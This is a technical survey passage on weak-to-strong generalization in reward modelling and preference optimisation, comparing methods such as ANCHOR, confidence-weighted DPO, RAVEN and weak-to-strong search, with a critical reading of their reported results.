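Combining generative fine-tuning with early stopping at the student's peak true accuracy raised PGR to about 30–40%. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls this stopping rule "cheating" because finding the peak requires gold labels. The 30–40% therefore estimates what a perfect stopping rule could achieve, and someone without gold labels could use only the generative fine-tuning.

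Generative fine-tuning does not use the teacher's labels, so the gain from it must come from the text of the responses and the strong model's pretrained knowledge. A reward model can therefore contain information that the weak labels lack, even when those labels are its only source of preferences, provided that the model is strong and retains its pretrained knowledge during training.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar preference data

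A reward term scores responses that the student writes during training, which may differ from those in the preference data. Le and colleagues study a related problem by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on others. They use three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They test each model on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in its category, without further training.

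Le and colleagues can't tell which difference between datasets causes a loss of accuracy, because the datasets in a category differ in several ways at once. The average prompt in HelpSteer3 has 565 tokens and the average preferred response has 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People chose the preferred responses in those two datasets, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings.

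In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B taught Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B taught Qwen3-8B. Each result is an average of three training runs. The six training datasets and two model pairs give 12 combinations for testing on the same dataset and 24 for testing on a different one.

The gaps between teacher and ceiling are often too small here for PGR to be reliable, so the paper adds three measures in accuracy points. Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset. Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset. Net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student fell below its teacher on the training dataset. For example, the naive Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.17 points on UltraFeedback but fell 3.06 points below it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score was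 −2.89.

Naive students usually stayed more accurate than their teachers on datasets they were not trained on. Their average lead was 1.2 points on the training dataset and 2.4 points on the others, and the student scored below its teacher in only one of the 24 transfers, by 0.04 points. However, they fell further behind a strong model trained on gold labels from the test dataset. The average gap was 1.01 points on the training dataset and 6.37 points on the others.

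The paper divides the larger gap into two parts by adding a strong model trained on gold labels from the student's own dataset. With every accuracy measured on the test dataset,

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{A_{\text{gold, test data}}-A_{\text{gold, training data}}}_{\text{change of dataset}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{gold, training data}}-A_{\text{weak, training data}}}_{\text{weak labels}}.$$

The subscripts give the kind of labels a strong model learned from and the dataset they came from. For instance, the naive Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful. The same model scored 60.98% when trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels and 72.64% when trained on Anthropic Helpful's gold labels. Of the 18.22-point gap between the first and last scores, 11.66 points come from the change of dataset and 6.56 from the weak labels.

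The table gives the averages for naive training and three alternatives: Burns and colleagues' confidence loss; SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model then chooses the label; and ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Gap on the training dataset | Gap on other datasets | Part due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
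| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

The change of dataset accounts for 5.22 points in every row because that figure comes from comparing two models trained on gold labels. SEAM had some of the best transfer results in the study, though its averages do not show this. Its Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 62.91% on Anthropic Helpful, ahead of the other methods, but only 58.36% on HelpSteer3, where its teacher scored 74.03%.

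### What the split implies

Naive students lose about as much from weak labels on unfamiliar data (1.15 points) as on familiar data (1.01 points). The large drop on unfamiliar data is therefore mostly a general weakness of reward models rather than a result of weak supervision. Removing all the damage from weak labels would close only about 18% of the average gap on other datasets. Collecting preference pairs that resemble the responses the reward term will score may improve it more than correcting the weak labels would, even if a weak model has to label the new pairs.

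The teachers in this study were nearly as accurate as the ceilings, with an average gap of 2.2 points on the training dataset, so their labels could do little harm. The naive students recovered 1.2 of those points. These results don't show that weak supervision is harmless, because a much weaker teacher would probably lower the students' accuracy more. Some of the teachers that Burns and colleagues used were far smaller relative to their students.

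The averages also combine very different cases. HelpSteer3 was the training dataset in only four of the 24 transfers, but those four account for more than half of the total loss due to weak labels. In nine transfers, the student trained on weak labels did better on the new dataset than the model trained on gold labels. Many of these differences are about the size of the variation between training runs, so the result for any one transfer is uncertain.

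The part due to the change of dataset averages 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness average is low partly because strong models trained on gold labels from Anthropic Harmless or RAIL predicted PKU-SafeRLHF's preferences better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did. For Llama, the RAIL-trained model scored 96.48% and the PKU-trained model 89.28%. The "ceiling" on PKU-SafeRLHF is therefore well below the accuracy the same model can reach.

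Some of the loss may be impossible to remove. If two datasets were labeled by different standards of helpfulness, a model that learns one dataset's preferences perfectly will still get some of the other's pairs wrong. The experiments don't separate these errors from failures to apply the same standard to new text.

### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suggest that training on a single dataset replaces some of the strong model's general features with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring or ANCHOR, keeps the student's activations close to those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For two responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

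$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\big[D(x,y_a)+D(x,y_b)\big],\qquad D(x,y)=\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is the student's activation at the $t$-th token of the response, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's activation at the same token, $T$ is the number of response tokens and $d$ is the length of each activation vector. The main version compares activations in the final layer, just before the part that outputs the score, and ignores the prompt tokens. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer in a representative run.

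ANCHOR reduced the average gap on other datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points. Its largest gain over naive training on datasets the student had not trained on was for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. That student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.42% to 61.15%, slightly above the 60.98% of the model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels. Better pairwise accuracy also improved the choice among four UltraFeedback responses. Averaged over the three helpfulness training datasets, ANCHOR's Llama students picked the best response 2.2 percentage points more often than naive students.

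In the paper's full table of accuracies, ANCHOR did worse than naive training in seven of the 24 transfers. The Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, 2.61 points below its weak teacher, while the naively trained student almost matched the teacher. Changing the strength of the anchoring or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. About half of ANCHOR's average improvement on other datasets comes from students trained on HelpSteer3, the dataset on which the researchers chose $\lambda$ for Llama. A few of ANCHOR's results also differ between the paper's tables, by up to 0.9 points.

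Moniri and Hassani's analysis suggests checking whether an ordinary penalty would work as well. Le and colleagues checked this with the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. They tried stopping training earlier, training fewer parameters, and the L2-SP penalty, which keeps the model's weights, rather than its activations, close to their pretrained values. The table shows the student's gain over its teacher in accuracy points.

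| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Fewer trained parameters | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

On the two unfamiliar datasets, L2-SP achieved about 70% of ANCHOR's average improvement over naive training and did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback. Much of the benefit therefore comes from limiting how far training moves the model, by any sensible method. The simpler methods did less well with Qwen on HelpSteer3. Early stopping and training fewer parameters left Qwen even further below its teacher than naive training did, while ANCHOR raised it 0.33 points above its teacher.

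The strongest anchoring tested, at $\lambda=10^{-2}$, kept the activations closest to the pretrained model's but gave lower accuracy than $\lambda=10^{-4}$. Le and colleagues trained a linear classifier with gold labels on the frozen activations of Llama models that had been trained on HelpSteer3. The classifier was 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful when the activations came from ANCHOR rather than naive training. This is some evidence that anchoring preserves useful information about preferences, although only for one model and one training dataset.

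### An earlier method for ordinary preference labels

Reward models trained without a weak teacher also lose pretrained features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from earlier research showing that a new, randomly initialised output layer can distort a pretrained model's features during fine-tuning. Their generalizable reward model keeps the original text-generating layer alongside the new reward layer, and both use the same internal activations. The training loss is

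$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ trains the text-generating layer. This term forces the activations to remain useful for writing text while they also learn to predict preferences. The researchers tried a DPO loss, a DPO loss without a reference model, and a loss that simply makes the preferred response more likely. The last was the cheapest and gave the most stable results.

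A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. Adding the simplest text loss to ordinary training raised its accuracy on new pairs from the same collection from 68.8% to 71.5%. Accuracy rose more on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 70.3% to 78.7%. With 400,000 training pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. A model with frozen pretrained features did worse than the ordinarily trained model on every test, scoring 63.9% on Unified-Feedback with the smaller dataset, so some change in the features was necessary, as with ANCHOR.

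These gains suggest that ANCHOR's results may understate the remaining harm from weak labels. Le and colleagues compare their anchored students with gold-trained models that have no anchoring, so the 0.23 points they attribute to weak labels reflect both the harm from those labels and any general benefit of anchoring. If anchoring also improves models trained on gold labels, as text-generation regularisation does, the remaining harm is larger than 0.23 points. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the ceiling model the same generative fine-tuning as the student.

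The simplest text loss trains the model to write the preferred response. With a weak teacher, that would be whichever response the teacher chose, so the teacher's mistakes would affect both terms of the loss. Generative fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains on all the responses, regardless of the labels.

### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In Le and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labels pairs from the same dataset it learned from. A teacher judging a new kind of response may make more mistakes, which would give the student worse labels to learn from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies this by training the teacher on one kind of data and having it label another.

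One preference experiment trains a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to judge helpfulness, then uses it to choose the better response in pairs compared on harmlessness. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student is trained on these choices with DPO, so it learns to write responses rather than score them. GPT-4o compares each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. Another experiment uses a teacher trained on summary preferences to label pairs in which the better response is the more human-like one.

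| Teacher's training data → student's training data | Teacher | Naive student | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 59.82 | 61.38 | 64.04 | 66.98 |
| Summaries → human-like responses | 57.50 | 67.86 | 70.37 | 83.00 |
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 59.82 | 61.49 | 63.60 | 66.98 |

The naive student had a higher win rate than its teacher in all three settings. On harmlessness, its PGR was 22% with the teacher trained on helpfulness and 23% with the teacher trained on harmlessness, which suggests that the unfamiliar data did almost no damage. However, these results can't show how much accuracy a teacher loses when it judges unfamiliar pairs, because the student with the mismatched teacher had three times as much training data, which could hide some of the harm from unfamiliar data. The teacher and ceiling scores are also identical in the two settings,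 although the teachers learned from different data.

The clear failures came from image classification. The researchers used AlexNet, an old and fairly weak classifier, to label pictures altered by blur, noise and other corruptions. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 corruption types. In one version of the experiment with glass blur, for example, AlexNet's accuracy was 9.56% and the student's was 7.82%. On unaltered images in related experiments, the student recovered most of the gap.

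The student also scored below its teacher on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images from different periods, but the difference (25.68% against 26.18%) is within the variation between runs. The gap was larger on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, when each teacher learned from different camera locations. The average teacher scored 53.80% and the naive student 48.41%. These failures may not occur in preference models, because the image students trained only a linear classifier on fixed features and some of the teachers were wrong on nine images out of ten. In the text-classification experiments, naive students scored higher than their teachers even on unfamiliar data.

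Jeon and colleagues propose a method called RAVEN, which combines several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between fitting the student to the weighted labels and moving weight towards the teachers whose labels best match the student's predictions. A teacher that disagrees with both the student and the other teachers gradually loses influence.

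DPO normally uses the labels only to decide which response is preferred, so the weights on the teachers would have no direct effect on its loss. RAVEN instead combines the teachers' rewards into a probability that the chosen response is better. The loss multiplies the chosen response's log-ratio by this probability and the rejected response's log-ratio by one minus it. The two responses count equally if the teachers are evenly divided, and the chosen one counts nine times as much if the combined probability is 90%.

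With three teachers trained on helpfulness, RAVEN's student had a win rate of 64.04% on harmlessness, compared with 62.73% for a student that gave the teachers equal weight. RAVEN uses no gold labels in this training. Its additional information comes from the strong model's pretrained knowledge and from differences between the teachers, though most of the teachers differed only in their random starting points. In the image experiments, the most accurate teacher usually ended up with the highest weight. The method depends on the student and most of the teachers being right often enough to identify the better teachers. If all the teachers made the same mistake, it would pass into the student's labels whatever the weights.

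## Preference losses trained on the weak model's judgements

A weak model can supervise a text-generating student by choosing the better of two responses, and the student then trains on these choices with DPO. Recent experiments suggest that students trained this way can do as well as students trained on human preferences. This comparison depends heavily on where the responses came from and how the researchers scored the students. Few experiments measure how much the preference loss adds to ordinary fine-tuning on the same weakly labelled data.

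### From a few human labels to a trained student

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, start with pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. They split the pairs into two parts. On the first part, they fine-tune a small model to write the preferred responses and then train it with DPO. They hide the human marks on the second part and use the small model to mark the preferred responses instead.

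For each hidden pair, the annotator computes the implicit reward of both responses and labels the one with the higher reward "chosen". It can therefore choose a response that the small model is still unlikely to write, as long as DPO made that response more likely.

The strong student also trains in two stages. It first learns to write the responses the annotator chose. The resulting model is then both the starting point and the reference model for DPO on the weakly labelled pairs.

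The annotator only labels the responses. In the main dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, other language models wrote them, so even a rejected response may be better than anything the annotator could produce. The student therefore learns from their text as well as from the weak labels, and the text can contain information the annotator lacks.

### Weak labels compared with human labels

After removing long examples, Tao and Li had 100,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF and used half of them to train the annotator, OPT-125M. The annotator had 125 million parameters, and the students had between 1.3 billion and 13 billion. For comparison, they trained each student again on the same pairs with the original human labels instead of the annotator's. They scored the students by gold reward, the average score that a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to their responses on test prompts.

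| Student | Weak labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

Weak labels also gave higher scores for all four OPT students on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, but the differences were small. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If these figures are indeed variances, the standard deviations are about 0.35, more than twice the difference between the averages. GPT-4 also compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts and preferred the weakly supervised version about half the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence that weak labels were as good as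 human labels than that they were better.

A larger annotator made little difference. The student, OPT-1.3B, scored 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with labels from a model of its own size and 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B. It scored 4.52 when GPT-4 labelled the pairs by following a written instruction, without training on the human preferences. The annotator did not need much human data either. When it trained on a sixteenth of the pairs, the student scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 when the student learned from human labels on the remaining pairs.

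### Whether the human-trained student is a ceiling

Tao and Li use the student trained on human labels to estimate fully supervised performance, but they evaluate responses with a reward model whose scores often conflict with those labels. The weak labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of pairs. On the rest, the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher 44.3% of the time, so many human labels were wrong by the evaluation's standard. A ceiling consistent with that standard would require a student trained to prefer the responses the reward model scores higher, which Tao and Li don't report. They also don't report the gold reward for OPT-125M's responses, so readers can't compute PGR from these results.

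Going by the same figures, more accurate labels can't explain why weakly supervised students scored slightly higher. If there are no ties, the reward model agrees with people on 55.7% of the pairs where the labels differ, so the human labels are about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the weak labels over the whole dataset. The average difference in gold reward between chosen and rejected responses is also larger for human labels (1.52 against 1.23).

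One possible explanation is that a small model's choices follow simpler rules than those of many different people, and a student can learn simple rules more easily. If the rules favour features that the reward model also scores highly, such as longer or more detailed answers, the student's score will rise. Tao and Li's results don't test this explanation, but they show that the kind of error matters. Randomly flipping human labels until 60.6% were unchanged gave a gold reward of 3.91, well below the 4.84 from weak labels that agreed with the human labels at the same rate. The annotator mostly disagreed with people about responses of similar quality, and those errors did less harm than random errors on pairs with a clear difference.

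Jeon and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, which did measure both teacher and ceiling, had a less favourable result. The weakly supervised DPO student recovered only 23% of the gap between them. The two experiments also used different judges, models and data, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear, but together they show that the pipeline doesn't always match human labels.

### How much of the gain comes from DPO

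In Tao and Li's experiments, OPT-1.3B had a gold reward of about 2.2 before any training, 3.83 after DPO alone and 4.84 after fine-tuning followed by DPO. They don't report a score for fine-tuning alone, so we can't tell how much DPO added to the fine-tuned model's score.

Two deliberately bad datasets give some indirect evidence. Tao and Li trained one student on only the pairs where the annotator contradicted the human labels, and it still scored 4.01, far above the untrained model. They trained another on a random set of roughly as many human-labelled pairs with every label reversed, and it scored 1.53, below the untrained model.

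Both datasets disagree with people on every pair, so agreement with human labels can't account for the difference. In the annotator's disagreements, the chosen responses were only slightly worse than the rejected ones, with average gold rewards of 5.17 and 5.53. The student could learn from good text, and the preference loss was unlikely to push it far in the wrong direction. With reversed labels, the chosen responses were the ones people had rejected. Their average gold reward was still roughly 4.2, so fine-tuning on them should have helped a model that started at 2.2. The preference loss presumably caused the fall, which suggests that it can help or harm a model considerably when one response is clearly better than the other.

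### Giving confident labels more weight

Since the annotator errs mostly on close pairs, a natural improvement is to give those pairs less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, call their version confidence-weighted preference optimisation. Their annotator is an ordinary reward model built from a small language model. If it gives the chosen response $y^+$ a score of $r_w(x,y^+)$ and the rejected response $y^-$ a score of $r_w(x,y^-)$, the pair's weight is

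$$C=2\big(\sigma(r_w(x,y^+)-r_w(x,y^-))-0.5\big).$$

The student then minimises the preference loss with each pair multiplied by its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[C\cdot\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^+,y^-)\big].$$

The sigmoid is the annotator's estimated probability $p$ that its choice is right, so the weight equals $p-(1-p)$, the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. A score difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. A pair with a difference of 3 therefore counts about 18 times as much as a pair with a difference of 0.1. The annotator gave a weight of 0.03 to one pair from HH-RLHF in which both replies read "You're welcome", although the dataset marks one of them as better.

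Afzali and colleagues measure gold reward accuracy, the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model scores the student's response above the one it gave before the preference stage. A result of 50% means the preference loss added nothing, so this measure isolates the effect of that loss better than Tao and Li's. In the table, the annotator trained on 30% of the human-labelled examples and labelled the other 70% for the student. The comparison student trained on all the human labels.

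| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, weighted weak labels | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted weak labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 72.9 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 |
| Helpfulness | 72.7 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 58.5 |
| Both (HH-RLHF) | 69.9 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 72.7 |
| TL;DR summaries | 59.5 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.4 |

OPT-125M supervised the OPT student, and Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised the Qwen student. Weighted weak labels gave higher results than full human labelling in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was OPT on the combined dataset.

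With 20% of the human labels, the weighted method scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for full labelling. The 69.7% equals the average of OPT-1.3B's full-label results for harmlessness and helpfulness. Each result comes from a single training run, and in the paper's tests with larger students, the standard deviation between parts of the test set was often 2 or 3 points. The 0.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that using 20% of the labels is better than using all of them, but it suggests that the results are nearly as good.

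A developer with few human labels could also train the strong student directly on them. Afzali and colleagues tried this at several split ratios, and training on the weighted weak labels gave better results at every ratio. In these tests, the weak model was worth using because it labelled extra pairs for the student.

### What the confidence weights contribute

Discarding the uncertain pairs also works, but less well than weighting them. Afzali and colleagues tested keeping only the 30% or 40% of pairs with the highest confidence. Weighting beat both cutoffs on all three HH-RLHF datasets with both students. For the Qwen student on the helpfulness dataset, the scores were 58.7% and 60.2% with the two cutoffs and 70.8% with weighting. The best cutoff also varied between datasets, so a developer would have to search for it.

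Weighting each pair by the probability $p$ itself reduced Qwen's average from 72.7% to 69.4%. Since $p$ never falls below 0.5, a pair for which the annotator's two options are equally likely still counts half as much as one with $p = 1$.

Part of the improvement over Tao and Li's method might come from better labels rather than from weights. In Afzali and colleagues' tests, their annotators agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.9% for annotators trained by Tao and Li's method. OPT-1.3B scored 65.9% on the combined dataset when trained on the better annotator's labels without weights and 69.9% with weights, which suggests that the weights themselves help. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's scores vary between tables. For example, OPT-1.3B trained on human labels scores 64.4% on this dataset in the table that includes the unweighted result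 and 71.5% in another.

The older annotator's poor agreement with people raises a more serious doubt about the evaluation. On the combined dataset, OPT-125M trained by Tao and Li's method chose the same response as people only 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet OPT-1.3B scored 66.7% after DPO on labels produced by this method. Labels that contain almost no information about human preferences should not improve response quality so much. Either the annotator detected something valuable that the human labels don't capture, or the reward model used for evaluation gives higher scores to a change in style that almost any consistent set of labels can produce.

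GPT-4's judgements support the second possibility in some cases. For OPT-13B on HH-RLHF, the reward model rated the DPO student above its starting point 56.9% of the time with human labels, 56.7% with plain weak labels and 61.3% with weighted weak labels. GPT-4's figures were 43.9%, 44.6% and 51.9%, so according to GPT-4 the preference stage made the first two students worse and barely changed the third. The disagreement was larger with identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The student trained this way on plain weak labels won 62.8% of comparisons according to the reward model and 33.5% according to GPT-4. The two evaluators agreed much more closely on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen students, where weighted DPO scored 80.6% with the reward model and 79.7% with GPT-4.

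Scores are also not directly comparable across label sources, because each student's baseline is its own starting point, a model fine-tuned on the responses that its label source chose. A student may score higher because its baseline was worse. The experiment also omits a student trained on human labels with the same confidence weights, so it does not show whether weak labels are as good as human labels or whether ignoring close pairs helps with labels from any source.

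### Where the weak annotator fails

All of these students learned from a fixed set of responses that resembled the annotator's training data. Afzali and colleagues also tried online DPO, in which the student writes new pairs of responses during training and the annotator labels them immediately. Online DPO is closer to reinforcement learning with a reward model.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 85.3% on HH-RLHF and 66.9% on TL;DR when the annotator was a separately trained reward model. It reached 55.1% and 46.2% with the weak annotator and confidence weights, so the preference stage made the student worse on TL;DR. Both annotators were 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, so size doesn't explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift, since the student's new responses differed from the pairs used to train the annotator. The confidence weights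 didn't solve the problem, probably because a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text.

The student also learns the annotator's biases. In another test, the annotator trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Increasing the annotator's share of helpfulness pairs from 50% to 80% raised the weighted student's helpfulness score from 63.6% to 67.1% and lowered its harmlessness score from 60.5% to 56.1%. The student always trained on an equal mixture, so the change must have come through the annotator's labels.

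### Preferences between solutions to mathematics problems

Earlier work applied preference losses to reasoning, where an answer is either right or wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used Llama2-70b as the student and three smaller models as teachers. Each teacher trained on correct solutions to half of the problems in a mathematics dataset and then wrote solutions to the other half. Naively fine-tuning the student on these solutions worked poorly, so the researchers developed a two-stage method.

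The first stage filters the weak labels. The student solves the same problems as the teacher, with a few of the teacher's solutions in its prompt, and training uses only the problems on which they reach the same answer. Two models that reason differently are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a wrong one.

The second stage uses a preference loss to make the student less likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak teacher leaves out the doubling and answers 15. After the first stage, the student samples several solutions that reach 25 in different ways. Because the student is confident in that answer, these solutions become the preferred responses and the teacher's solution becomes the rejected one.

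This method uses the weak model's output but relies on the student to judge which solution is better. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, supervised fine-tuning on filtered data in the first stage improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 26.99 points over naive fine-tuning. The preference stage added 8.49 points, about a quarter of the total gain. On the harder problems in MATH, a dataset of competition questions, the student after both stages outperformed the same model trained on correct solutions.

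Neither stage uses correct answers to the student's problems, so any new information must come from the student's pretrained knowledge. This fits the earlier calculation in which the student's prior can reverse the teacher's ranking. It also means that a student that is confidently wrong will reject a correct solution from the teacher.

In *MACPO* (2024), weak teachers and strong students learn from each other by training repeatedly on preference pairs. These pairs reinforce good responses that are unfamiliar to the model being trained and penalise bad ones that are familiar to it. This is meant to avoid the collapse that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) instead uses contrastive decoding to improve the weak model's outputs.

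### Learning from failed attempts in interactive tasks

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take a series of actions in three environments. In WebShop, a model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request. In AlfWorld, it does household tasks described in text, and in ScienceWorld, it carries out simple scientific experiments. The weak teacher is Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, and the student is Llama-2-13B.

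The teacher attempts each task several times, and the researchers combine its attempts into a tree. Attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch until they diverge. If one continuation leads to a better result than another, the two form a preference pair for DPO. Because the pair shares its earlier steps, the loss concentrates on the decision that led to the different results. In a test on AlfWorld with Llama3-8B as the student, training on these pairs gave an average reward of 61.9, compared with 60.4 for pairs of complete attempts matched at random.

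The weak model produces the attempts, and the simulated environment scores each one, for example by checking whether the purchase meets the request. The preference loss therefore contains information from outside the weak model, unlike the losses in the HH-RLHF experiments. Because it needs this score, the method can't be used for tasks whose results nobody can check.

Ye and colleagues also use the same tree without a preference loss. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches more often while still trying neglected ones, finds a path for each task that the environment scores highly. The student then learns to reproduce these paths by supervised fine-tuning. This gave a higher average reward than the preference loss in every comparison they report, including those with Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama2-70B as students. On WebShop, Llama2-13B scored 56.9 with the selected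 paths and 53.2 with the preference loss.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the search can combine parts of different attempts into one path. The paper is also unclear about whether the students started from a strong model already trained on expert demonstrations. It calls the supervision purely weak, but describes several results as improvements on such a model. If the students started from it, some of their ability came from those demonstrations.

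The PGR also depends on the choice of ceiling. Ye and colleagues use a strong model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations and then trained with DPO to prefer the experts' attempts to its own, which gives the preference-trained student a PGR of 0.54 on WebShop. If the ceiling were instead a strong model only fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which scored 51.0, the student's PGR would be 1.56.

### Scores with and without the preference loss

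The table compares each preference-trained student with the closest available version trained without a preference loss. Scores are comparable only within a row. For Afzali and colleagues, the score without the loss is 50 by definition. For Ye and colleagues, it is the score after fine-tuning on the paths found by tree search.

| Source and task | Teacher → student | Without preference loss | With preference loss | Ceiling | PGR with preference loss |
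|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li, HH-RLHF | OPT-125M → OPT-1.3B | Not reported | 4.84 | No true ceiling; 4.63 with human labels | Cannot be computed |
| Afzali and colleagues, HH-RLHF | OPT-125M → OPT-1.3B | 50 | 69.9 | No true ceiling; 71.9 with human labels | Cannot be computed |
| Afzali and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 75.2 | No true ceiling; 72.7 with human labels | Cannot be computed |
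| Yang, Ma and Liu, GSM8K | Gemma-2b → Llama2-70b | 26.99 points above naive | 35.48 points above naive | Student trained on correct solutions | Cannot be computed from gains alone |
| Ye and colleagues, WebShop | Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-13B | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 0.54 |
| Ye and colleagues, ScienceWorld | Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-13B | 58.2 | 55.4 | 56.9 | 0.90 |
| Ye and colleagues, AlfWorld | Llama-2-7B → Llama-2-13B | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 0.79 |

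For the three interactive tasks, the PGR without the preference loss is higher, at 0.88, 1.08 and 0.89.

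## Using the weak model's own improvement as the reward

Tao and Li's annotator uses its implicit reward only to choose between two responses, so the student never learns how much their rewards differed. Other methods use the reward itself, which is the log-ratio of the probabilities the weak model assigns to a response after and before its preference or reinforcement training.

Let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the weak model's probabilities before and after training, and let $s$ be the student's starting probabilities. Most of these methods aim at the distribution derived earlier for this reward,

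$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto s(y\mid x)\left(\frac{w_1(y\mid x)}{w_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the student follows the weak model's change. They differ mainly in which responses they score and in how they move the student towards this target.

### Steering a large model without training it

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the large model unchanged and uses the log-ratio to choose among its outputs. The large model generates several short continuations of a response. The two small models score each partial response by $\log(w_1/w_0)$, and the search extends the best ones. In the tests with GPT-2 as the small model, the search kept four partial responses at a time and tried four five-token continuations of each. The method needs only text from the large model, so it also works with models available only through a paid API.

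The small model's training rewarded complete responses, so it isn't obvious that the log-ratio of half a response means anything. The justification assumes that the small model reached the exact optimum of its KL-penalised problem. In that case, for the $t$-th token,

$$\beta\log\frac{w_1(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{w_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=V_t-V_{t-1}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and $V_t$ is its value after $t$ tokens. The value is the expected reward, minus the KL penalty, if the trained small model finishes the response. For a complete response, $V_t$ is the actual reward. Adding up the terms cancels the intermediate values and leaves $V_t-V_0$, where $V_0$ depends only on the prompt. A partial response therefore scores well if the small model is likely to finish it well.

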